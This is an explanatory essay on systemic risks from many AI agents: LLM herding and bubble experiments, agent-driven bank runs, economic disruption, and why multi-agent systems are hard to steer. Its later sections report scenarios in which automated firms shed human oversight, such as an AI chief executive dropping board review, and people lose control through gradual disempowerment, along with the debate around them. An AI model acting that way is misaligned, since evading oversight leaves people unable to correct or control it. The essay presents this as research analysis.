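The language models followed their own private signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version, while the professionals had done so in 46–51%. The models ignored their signals in at most 9% of decisions, and the professionals in about 20%. When the models ignored their signals and traded, they usually went against the crowd. In the first version, the professionals made outright errors, such as selling on good news and buying on bad, in 3.4% of decisions, and the models never did.

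However, the models also missed opportunities to profit by following others. Hansen and Lee therefore repeated the experiment and told the models when herding was the best choice in theory. The models then followed the crowd more often, though still reluctantly. This matters because financial firms will probably adapt models to make money, and in the second version of the market, traders make more money by copying others.

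Small changes could also impair the models' judgement. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the reverse of their usual meanings, the models rarely made the rational choice. The instructions stated what each colour meant, so a system that only applied the rules would have made the same decisions as before.

Hansen and Lee see a possible benefit for financial stability, but their experiment measures only imitation. Each agent received its own signal, and the researchers deliberately set aside similarity that comes from using the same models. Two agents that never observe each other can still place the same order if they read the same news and interpret it the same way. Such agents would pass a test for herding even though their orders are highly correlated.

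Other studies that Hansen and Lee cite suggest this is a real concern. One found that language models' answers varied less than people's in experiments on price expectations. Another found that models shared a preference for the shares of large companies and for trading against trends. Hansen and Lee also list the flash crash among the results of human irrationality, but programs carried out much of it, and programs can produce a crash even when they follow their rules perfectly.

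### Bubbles in mixed markets

An experiment with 15 models shows that using more varied models can cause problems of its own. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models have an equivalent of "animal spirits", the economist John Maynard Keynes's term for the urges that lead people to act without calculating.

Six agents at a time forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset paid an average of 3 per period, and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value, the worth of all its future payments, was 3/0.05 = 60. The agents knew the payment and the interest rate. They also knew that their forecasts affected demand for the asset, but they didn't know the exact formula that turned forecasts for the next period into the current price:

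price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If all six agents forecast 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98, so the forecasts are close to the price even though the asset is trading 63% above its value. The agents earned up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy, and none if they were off by 7 or more. When all six forecast 100, each earns about 1,204 points. An agent that alone forecast 60 would earn nothing, since the price would still be about 92.

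When all six agents in a market used the same model, the results varied widely depending on the model. Some of the most advanced models settled on the fundamental value. Some weaker models also avoided bubbles but did not closely fit economists' standard model of rational forecasting. Others produced bubbles like those in the original experiment with people. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble only when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods.

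In mixed markets, the same combination of models could lead the price to settle near 60 in one run and to bubble repeatedly in another. A bubble could form even if only a minority of agents used models prone to bubbles. The advanced models did not reliably steady the market, and some began to follow the trend when surrounded by agents that predicted a rising price would keep rising. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about what the other agents would do, which raised its profits but made prices more volatile.

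The agents' reward partly explains this. They earned points for predicting the price, so during a bubble they scored best by predicting that it would keep rising. Unlike real investors, they couldn't profit by selling an overpriced asset, and there were no outside traders to bring prices down. But many fund managers also suffer if they leave a rising market too soon. A developer who tested an advanced model only with copies of itself could find it stable, then see it contribute to a bubble when it interacts with different agents.

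The two experiments' results are compatible. In Hansen and Lee's market, an agent could profit by using its private information about the asset, while in the other, agents' earnings depended on one another's expectations. Real markets have both features, and their relative importance changes with conditions. The experiments also used different models, and the four in the Federal Reserve study are now old.

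### When agreement helps

Agents may also agree because they are all correct. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models are more correlated, and that this correlation helps or harms depending on the information the models share. Kim and colleagues similarly found that more accurate models had more of their errors in common.

The formula for order flow also shows why the quality of shared information matters. Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate a company's value and are typically wrong by $10. The average of their estimates is typically wrong by about 32 cents if their errors are independent, but by about $5.50 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, adding more agents barely improves the average.

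If all 1,000 agents read a correct report that a company has overstated its profits, they sell together and the price soon reflects the truth. Preventing those sales would only let some investors overpay for longer. If the report is a forgery, the same agents push the price to the wrong level just as quickly. Both cases produce a thousand similar sales in a few seconds, so a regulator can't tell from the trades alone whether the market is working well.

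Correct information can also lead to an unstable response. The information may justify a 5% fall in price, but if every agent sells before seeing the effect of the others' sales, the price may fall by 15%. Hansen and Lee note that even optimal herding can push prices too far or spread trouble to other markets. A fall can also force investors who borrowed money to buy an asset to sell it, regardless of what they think it is worth.

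### How agents could speed up a bank run

A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. If customers fear that the bank will fail, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, and their withdrawals can cause it to fail.

A share that falls far enough will usually attract a buyer, but bank deposits lack this check because a bank pays out each deposit at full value until it can't pay at all. Hansen and Lee describe a version of their market in which the price stays fixed at 50, and ignoring one's own signal becomes profitable as soon as purchases outnumber sales by two. A bank run is similar in that each withdrawal makes waiting look more dangerous without making withdrawal more expensive.

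Barr warned that even legitimate AI agents working for ordinary customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He described how an agent that manages a customer's money might notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs that a bank is in trouble, and move the deposit automatically.

Suppose a bank has $15 billion in cash and can raise another $2 billion an hour by borrowing against its loans. Customers want to withdraw $40 billion. If they withdraw it over 20 hours, the bank can pay them all because it can borrow another $40 billion in that time. If their AI agents send the same requests within an hour, the bank has only $17 billion and must stop paying.

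Bank runs were already getting faster before AI agents arrived. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Barr, reported that customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 that year and that the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. People made those decisions, and many of them ran similar businesses and got their news from the same sources. Agents would remove some of the remaining delay in withdrawals.

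Agents could also make customers more likely to leave in the first place. Suppose a customer would lose $20,000 if the bank failed, and values the time and trouble of moving the money at $50. Moving is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 0.25%. If an agent can move the money for 10 cents, the threshold falls to 0.0005%, which is 500 times smaller. The inconvenience of moving money helped protect banks from withdrawals, although it wasn't designed to. Agents remove that inconvenience, just as the assistant that reserved every table in town removed the effort of booking.

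Deposit insurance reduces this danger because customers whose money is fully insured have little to gain by fleeing, but they may still move it for a better rate. Someone with $10,000 in an account that pays 1% could earn another $300 a year at 4%, and an agent can check rates every day. A bank that depends on customers not bothering to compare rates could lose much of its funding this way. Other agents might then take the outflow as a sign of trouble and move uninsured money too. This can happen even if every agent has accurate information and sound instructions.

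The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole UK financial system, reached a similar view in its November 2026 assessment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each system pursued its intended objective.

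Agents might make bank runs rarer, but only if they can rely on one another not to withdraw. A person who hears a rumour may panic, while an agent could read the bank's accounts and find nothing wrong. Hansen and Lee's experiment gives this some support, since the models in it tended not to copy others. But a bank with sound loans can still run out of cash. If an agent expects enough other agents to withdraw, the best choice for its own customer is to withdraw first, however healthy the accounts look. The agents are in much the same position as the ten services on the booking site, except that the losses depend on who moves first.

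Banks also have trouble telling whose instructions an agent is following. Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks could not verify that the agents were authorised or confirm that the actions matched the customers' wishes. During a run, a bank that accepts every such request may lose money to fraud, while one that blocks them all may prevent customers who want to leave from withdrawing their money, and could frighten the rest. Some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. Business Quarter reports that the committee also found it unresolved who is liable and who pays compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong.

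### How much autonomy AI has in finance

These dangers depend on agents having the authority to trade or move money, and so far few do. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of financial firms. Business Quarter gives the shares that reported using agents at each level of autonomy:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
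| Take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, since it may use different agents for different jobs. The figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents handle or how many agents trade. One large bank in the bottom row could matter more than a hundred small firms in the top row.

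Other evidence also suggests that finance makes limited use of autonomous AI. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used it for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that consumers mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. In November Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, and the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited. Neither central bank has reported a run or crash driven by language-model agents, so such events are still only a forecast.

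Requiring a person to approve each action before it takes effect, known as having a human in the loop, slows decisions down but doesn't necessarily make them differ from one another. If a thousand fund managers ask the same model about the same news and usually accept its advice, their orders will be correlated even though a person approved each one. The survey's 80% figure gives some indication of how far similarity could already have spread, while the 2% figure is closer to a measure of speed. The survey alone can't establish whether the firms' decisions have become more alike, because that depends on which models they use and how often people overrule them.

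It also covers only financial firms, not their customers. A bank might give its own agents no authority and still face thousands of requests from its depositors' agents. Banks have found agents in retail accounts, which suggests that this has begun, though Barr gave no count in the reported remarks. For bank runs, the number of customers who let an agent move their money may matter more than anything a survey of banks can measure.

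Central banks' warnings about AI in 2026 also covered much more than agents. When the Bank of England called AI a growing threat in July, it stressed investors' bets on the technology, heavy borrowing by AI companies and cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that by late September the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was saying that technology made financial risks more intertwined. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87% of contacts named AI as an important risk. The worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure is weak evidence that people in finance expect agents to cause a crash.

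Funds that own the same shares can be forced to sell together even if people make every decision. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, warned in November that investment funds could lose money on their AI holdings if expectations changed. Customers might then withdraw their money and force the funds to sell, which would do more damage where holdings were concentrated or bought with borrowed money. If agents also manage the funds' trades, the funds will have less time to find buyers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also reports that firms and public authorities rely heavily on a small cluster of outside providers.

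## Could AI services change the wider economy faster than institutions can adapt?

AI services could disrupt an economy over months and years, as well as within the hours or days that a market crash or bank run can take. They could change which tasks companies pay people to do and which companies do those tasks. Much of this change would be welcome because it would make many services cheaper. The danger is that jobs, tax revenue and legal responsibilities move faster than schools, tax authorities and courts can adjust.

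### Faster building and cheaper delegation

In Drexler's model, AI services build new AI services, which shortens the time from an idea to an automated task. How much time this saves depends on the steps AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a company needs twelve months to automate a task: six to build the software, three to connect it to existing systems, and three to train staff and satisfy its lawyers, insurer and regulator. If AI cuts the building time to a week, the project still takes just over six months, about half the original time. If AI also cuts the connecting time to a week, the project takes three and a half months, nearly all of it spent on training and approvals. The company then has a strong reason to rush or skip those steps.

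Cheaper delegation could also change the economy by lowering transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market, such as finding a supplier, bargaining, writing a contract and monitoring the work. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine what a company makes itself and what it buys. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents could do many of these tasks at very low cost. They can also run many negotiations at once and continue them for months.

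Suppose a company can design its packaging itself for $100,000, including $25,000 for managing the staff. An outside firm would charge $80,000, but finding, bargaining with and monitoring that firm would cost another $30,000, so the company does the work itself. If AI agents cut the $30,000 to $5,000, hiring the firm costs $85,000 and the company's own designers lose the work. But if agents also cut the cost of managing staff to $5,000, doing the work in-house costs $80,000 and the designers keep it. Agents can therefore break companies up or help them grow, depending on how far each cost falls.

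*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why AI agents might lead companies to grow. Human organisations become hard to run as they expand, because people communicate slowly and need supervision. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a company can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. In a model they describe, the cost of keeping different skills in one company falls gradually, but the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Large firms don't necessarily harm consumers, but a competition authority could have little time to react after years of stability.

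Cheap delegation to AI agents also creates work. If a repair is worth $200 to a homeowner and a plumber charges $150, but arranging it takes an evening that the homeowner values at $80, the total cost is $230 and the homeowner won't hire the plumber. If an agent arranges the repair for $1, the total falls to $151 and the repair is worthwhile.

Other forces could limit the gains. Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion, for example when agents write so many job applications that employers struggle to find the right candidate. Sellers may make prices harder to compare, and platforms may keep out agents they don't control. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

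### The J-curve and hyper-adoption

In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, compared AI to electricity and the internet, whose potential lay in reshaping whole production processes. Such reshaping takes time and money, so productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve.

A company of 100 people might assign ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Its output would fall by 10% for a year, because those ten would no longer be producing what it sells. If output then rose to 30% above its original level, the company would make up the loss in four months. But anyone who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI had made the company less productive.

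Tomašev and colleagues contrast this pattern with "hyper-adoption", in which agents spread rapidly once common standards make them almost free to integrate. The two accounts differ mainly in how much they assume it costs to integrate an agent into a business.

National employment and productivity figures can't distinguish the J-curve from hyper-adoption early on, because they may barely change either while companies reorganise or just before integration becomes cheap. A more useful measure would be what comparable companies spend, in money and staff time, each time they add an agent to an existing process. If the tenth deployment costs nearly as much as the first, and only companies that have reorganised become more productive, the J-curve is the better description. If the cost drops steeply, and companies that have changed little else benefit within weeks of a new model's release, hyper-adoption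 has begun.

Agents might eventually do much of the reorganising that adoption requires, by rewriting old software and documenting procedures that employees know but have never written down. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence that adoption will stay slow.

### What companies have done so far

About 20% of EU companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports this Eurostat figure from the ECB's November 2026 special feature on AI adoption. The share of euro-area employees using AI tools was higher, at 40% in 2025, up from 26% in 2024, according to Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Prepares for Digital Transformation* (2026).

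These figures show that AI is spreading quickly, but not how deeply companies rely on it, because a firm that uses AI only to translate emails counts the same as one that has handed its purchasing to AI agents. The special feature also warns that surveys define AI differently and question different groups, so their results aren't directly comparable. It cites Anthropic's finding that people delegated the whole task in 39% of task-oriented conversations on Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% in January. That suggests a move from assistance to automation, but only among one company's users, and the data are more than a year old.

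Hiring in Europe looks more like the early part of a J-curve. An ECB analysis described by Cyprus Mail (2026) found no sign that AI was replacing jobs overall. Some companies seemed to be hiring extra people to develop and introduce AI while continuing to work in the old way, as the J-curve predicts. However, many German companies told the ifo Institute that they expected AI to lead to some job cuts within five years.

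Banks' assessments of their borrowers hint at which companies might lose. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, studied banks' estimates of the chance that private firms in four large euro-area economies would default. After ChatGPT's release, banks lowered these estimates by about 5% in industries highly exposed to AI, for example from 2% to 1.9%. But the estimates became less favourable to market leaders relative to their competitors, and the leaders also received relatively less credit. Banks thus seem to expect AI to help smaller rivals catch up rather than to produce an economy with a few giant firms. Their estimates mostly reflect AI as a tool, though, and agents that can run large organisations could have a different effect.

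### Call centres and the first rung of the ladder

Call centres are a good place to look for early job losses, because language models can do much of the work and companies can measure the results. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

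The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative jobs before ChatGPT. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the difference, though other changes that affected only call centres could.

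Job growth in the Philippines, a major centre of the industry, seems to contradict this. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites the industry association's report that contact centres and business-processing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. That is growth of about 3.7%.

Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes business processing as well as call centres, and the global decline began in high-income countries, so some work may have moved abroad. AI could encourage such moves by reducing language barriers. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early AI translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. Philippine hiring might also have been faster without AI, so growth there does not rule out displacement.

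Punongbayan also cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, a call centre handling the same number of issues would need about 13% fewer workers, and it would have to attract 15% more business to keep them all. The Philippine industry has lowered its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million, but Punongbayan sees this partly as a correction of an overambitious plan. US proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring, which makes the effect of AI even harder to isolate.

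The global fall amounts to about 2% a year. An industry can shrink that slowly without dismissing anyone, because employers can replace fewer of the workers who leave. The people who lose out are then those who would otherwise have been hired. This fits evidence from the United States, where the ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* finds muted effects on total employment but growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations. A Stanford study cited by Punongbayan found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers call their results descriptive rather than causal.

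### What forecasters expect

The ECB's staff estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points over the next decade, according to Crowdfund Insider. After ten years, productivity would be about 2–4% higher than it would be without AI. By contrast, Hadfield and Koh note that some growth models predict explosive growth if AI automates research and the returns to research don't diminish steeply.

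The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked about a much higher threshold. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

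Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. These dates leave out the chance that it doesn't happen this century, so multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The question covered ability, price and agreement among the panel, but not how many companies would use the system or how many people would lose work. A system that costs five times as much as an employee could meet the definition and replace few people. AI could also take over most call centre work long before it surpassed leading professionals in every occupation. The year 2050 is therefore a poor estimate of when serious disruption would begin.

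Some of the panel's forecasts may also have been too cautious. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours on that measure before the survey closed in May.

### Why institutions adapt slowly

Retraining is slow partly because nobody knows which jobs will last. Punongbayan asks "upskill into what?" and argues that training programmes should be tied to demonstrated demand. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of workers who moved out of call centres in middle-income countries reached technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. If AI also takes over the simple tasks on which beginners learn, employers may later find too few experienced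 people to hire.

Insurers need a record of past losses to set a price. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 companies' agents and one company in 1,000 makes a claim each year. The insurer would see about five claims a year and need about 25, or five years of data, to estimate the claim rate to within roughly 20%. By then, the companies may have replaced the models behind their agents many times. Agents that share a model can also fail together, so covering more companies may not spread the risk. Tomašev and colleagues propose premiums that reflect each agent's risk, but insurers can't calculate those without relevant data.

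Governments that depend on taxing wages can also lose revenue when AI services replace employees. For example, an employee who earns $50,000 and pays 30% in tax contributes $15,000. If a $10,000 AI service replaces the employee, the company's profit rises by $40,000, and a 20% profit tax brings in $8,000. The government loses $7,000, apart from any tax the AI provider pays, at a time when the former employee may need support. If the employee worked in Manila and the company is in Chicago, the Philippines loses the $15,000 and may collect no tax on the added profit. Changing the tax rules requires legislation and perhaps agreement between countries.

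Courts usually cannot act until someone brings a dispute, and existing law fits AI agents badly. Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. A principal is normally responsible for what an agent does within its authority, but the limits of that authority are unclear if the instruction was only to make a million dollars. Legislators could require every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for all its actions, though this would depart from the usual limits on liability. Or they could let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation, but the agent would then need assets that a court could seize.

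Agents could also lengthen court delays by making claims cheaper to file. If a court still decides 1,000 cases a month but now receives 1,500, its backlog grows by 6,000 in a year, and a new claimant waits six months longer.

Regulators often work with old information. The EU adoption figures in the ECB's November 2026 feature are for 2025, and the feature calls for better data. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to license agents for fields such as law and finance. But a licence based on tests of one model may offer little assurance after the developer replaces that model.

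Some delays in public institutions are deliberate, since hearing both sides of a case and consulting the public take time. Institutions could use AI to speed up the rest of their work, but relying on it for more and more decisions could gradually reduce human influence.

Private institutions can sometimes move faster. Shahidi and colleagues describe how Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, introduced a feature that lets site owners charge AI agents for access. Cloudflare did not have to wait for a new law, and a similar fee could have prevented the overload on the booking site. But Cloudflare acted on a problem that its own customers wanted solved. Companies have much less reason to pay for retraining people they no longer employ or never hired.

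## Why is a system of many AI decision-makers hard to steer?

Cloudflare could make AI agents pay for access because their requests pass through its network on the way to its customers' websites. Nobody has a comparable position in the agent economy as a whole, where AI agents buy, sell and delegate among themselves. People can correct a single AI system by retraining it, changing its instructions or switching it off. But when thousands of systems with different owners produce a bad result together, there may be no single system to correct.

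### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. AI agents greatly increase the number of contributors.

Imagine a reservoir that supplies 100 farms, each with its own irrigation agent. The reservoir runs dry if more than 60 agents draw water on the same day, and one day 80 do. If any one of those 80 had held back, the other 79 would still have drained it. Each of their farmers can truthfully say that their own agent made no difference, and nobody could identify a single culprit, even with a record of every decision. To prevent this, at least 20 agents would have had to hold back on the same day, which none of them could arrange alone.

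No single instruction reaches all the agents. A user may be able to instruct only one agent. A developer can change many agents at once by updating its model, but not those that run on a rival's model or a downloaded copy. A government's rules usually apply only within its borders. Instructions can also get lost as agents pass them on. If each hand-off has an independent 95% chance of preserving a restriction, the restriction has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten hand-offs.

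Governments usually regulate the operators of AI systems and leave them to control the systems. Korinek and Balwit point out that this works only if the operator obeys the rules and the system does what the operator wants. They therefore favour imposing some rules on AI systems directly, which can also make violations easier to find. Bias in lending was hard to establish when individual loan officers made the decisions, but an auditor can run thousands of test applications through an algorithm. Rules for individual systems help less in the reservoir example, because no agent did anything wrong by itself. The farms need a limit on their total use, and somebody has to know how much water there is and divide it up.

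### Whose goals should the system serve?

Even someone who could instruct every agent would have to decide what to tell them. Korinek and Balwit say a system has direct alignment if it serves its operator's goals and social alignment if it serves society's. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and only social alignment has failed. Better engineering would help only in the first case, although the software and the harm are the same in both.

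Direct alignment requires an operator to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and get the system to act on it correctly. For social alignment, the first of these steps is much harder because people disagree. Suppose an agent controls a city's traffic lights and can give priority to buses, bicycles or cars. Three residents rank the options:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
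|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Buses | Bicycles | Cars |
| Ben | Bicycles | Cars | Buses |
| Cleo | Cars | Buses | Bicycles |

Suppose an AI agent must choose between buses, bicycles and cars on behalf of three people. Two of the three prefer buses to bicycles, two prefer bicycles to cars, and two prefer cars to buses. Whichever option the agent chooses, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet a few modest conditions of fairness, unless one person's ranking decides everything.

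Korinek and Balwit leave open the possibility of social alignment. Ana, Ben and Cleo may all agree that the lights should let ambulances through, and an agent can follow the preferences people share while leaving the rest to politics or individual choice. Larger groups agree on less, so a company can usually settle more questions than a country can, and a country more than the world. But nearly everyone wants to avoid human extinction, and probably also wants to avoid machines that displace all human labour while leaving people without the means to live. Steering a system away from outcomes that almost everyone rejects is a more modest and realistic aim than choosing the outcome it should reach.

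*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts the problems of delegating to AI by the number of principals (the people or institutions that delegate) and the number of agents (the AI systems that act for them). Much alignment research considers one principal and one agent. In the experiments described earlier, the clinic's coordinator was one agent with many principals, while the nine agents writing the sepsis program had a single principal. An open market has many of both, so people have to settle disputes among themselves as well as control the agents.

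Critch and Krueger reviewed 29 areas of AI research for how they might affect human survival. They were especially concerned about "prepotent" AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and could not be stopped by people. A network of ordinary services could fit this description if people came to depend on it too heavily to switch it off. They also warned that progress in any of the 29 areas could do harm if people deploy the results carelessly. For instance, teaching agents to cooperate could help them settle disputes or collude.

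### Competition and the slow human check

In 2021 Critch described how competition could push people out of decisions that they never meant to give up. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story of a "production web":

1. Several technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff too.
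2. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade mainly with one another. With robots and highly flexible factories, they eventually need nothing from companies outside their network. Most of their workers leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records they would have used to audit them.
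5. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show the harm to consumers that competition law looks for. Even board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people.
6. People realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water or oxygen eventually runs out.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter ones give way. A third takes months instead of years.

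Critch calls the production web a robust agent-agnostic process, which means it tends to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example of such a process is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Competition has a similar effect in the production web. If a company slows down so that people can check its decisions, it loses business to a faster company, and the economy stays about as automated as before.

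Aligning or shutting down a single system may therefore achieve little. Critch notes that it can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's plan than by persuading that person to leave the group. He recommends giving agents strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure. He adds that some such processes are beneficial, and supports a proposal for companies to compete to provide better regulation.

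The story shows how such a disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. It assumes that companies keep making whatever change is most efficient, but large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to a service without people. In the discussion that followed, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival societies would race to give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. These estimates were personal judgements and did not come from a model.

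### Would it be enough to align each AI with its user?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the production web mostly describes AI systems that fail their own users. He argued that shareholders want a company to benefit them, so an aligned automated manager would hand over the profits when they asked and warn the board if it saw disaster coming. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not why the proceeds never reach the owners. If food became desperately scarce, the owners' AI systems would work as hard to get them food as they had to build factories.

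Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a company little. He imagined an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and an owner who reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is simply proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller still. The owner's wealth grows by a factor of

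10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

which means losing about 31% of the original share over an enormous expansion. But the result depends heavily on the size of the handicap. If human checks halved a company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and it would lose 99% of its share.

Critch gives an example of how a company could drift from what its board wants. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would be at a disadvantage against faster competitors. Critch considers such a chief executive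 largely aligned, because it follows the board's instructions.

Christiano called the system misaligned because alignment research is supposed to prevent systems that keep their owners content while drifting further from what they really want. He and Critch disagreed partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treated it as a matter of degree and warned that small errors add up. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what people value and the losses compound, 10,000 decisions preserve only about 37%. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but the meetings were meant to correct them.

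A more practical disagreement is about how much profit a company loses to board review. Suppose an automated manager can close 1,000 equally profitable deals a month. A board that must approve every deal but can get through only 100 gives up 90% of the profit. If it reviews just ten and loses all of them through delay, it gives up 1%. Competition would quickly eliminate the first kind of board, but the second might survive for decades. However, the 990 deals that nobody reviews could change the company's direction. If each one replaces a supplier run by people with an automated one, after a few years the company may have no human-run suppliers to go back to.

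### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power.

People deliberately influence the economy, the state and culture, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and citizens who obey most laws without being forced to, so even dictators have to keep enough people reasonably content. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that ruins its followers' communities tends to disappear with them.

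Institutions' dependence on human work helps protect people's interests, but this protection weakens if AI does the work. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Workers and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement more likely. AI systems could also spread ideas among themselves that would once have needed human believers to survive. Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in others. For example, voters might try to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money on lobbying and persuading voters.

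Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. If their total income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall from 100% to 2%. In the absolute case, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and other necessities, and some people can no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not mean workers were safe.

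### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most detailed criticism comes from Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earns a wage, the owners of companies still collect profits, and at present those owners are people. They can let AI systems invest for them without checking each decision, so they don't have to hand over ownership to stay competitive. If AI systems did earn income, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. As long as people have most of the money, producers of films, news and everything else will still have to please them.

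This argument suggests that owners would be protected, but not the many people who own very little. Davidson accepts that power could become extremely concentrated without anyone planning it, but he doubts that the people at the top would lose control as well. A few dozen people run the most powerful governments and AI companies. Honest AI systems would warn them if they were about to lose everything, and they deal with one another often enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that all people losing power despite solving technical alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

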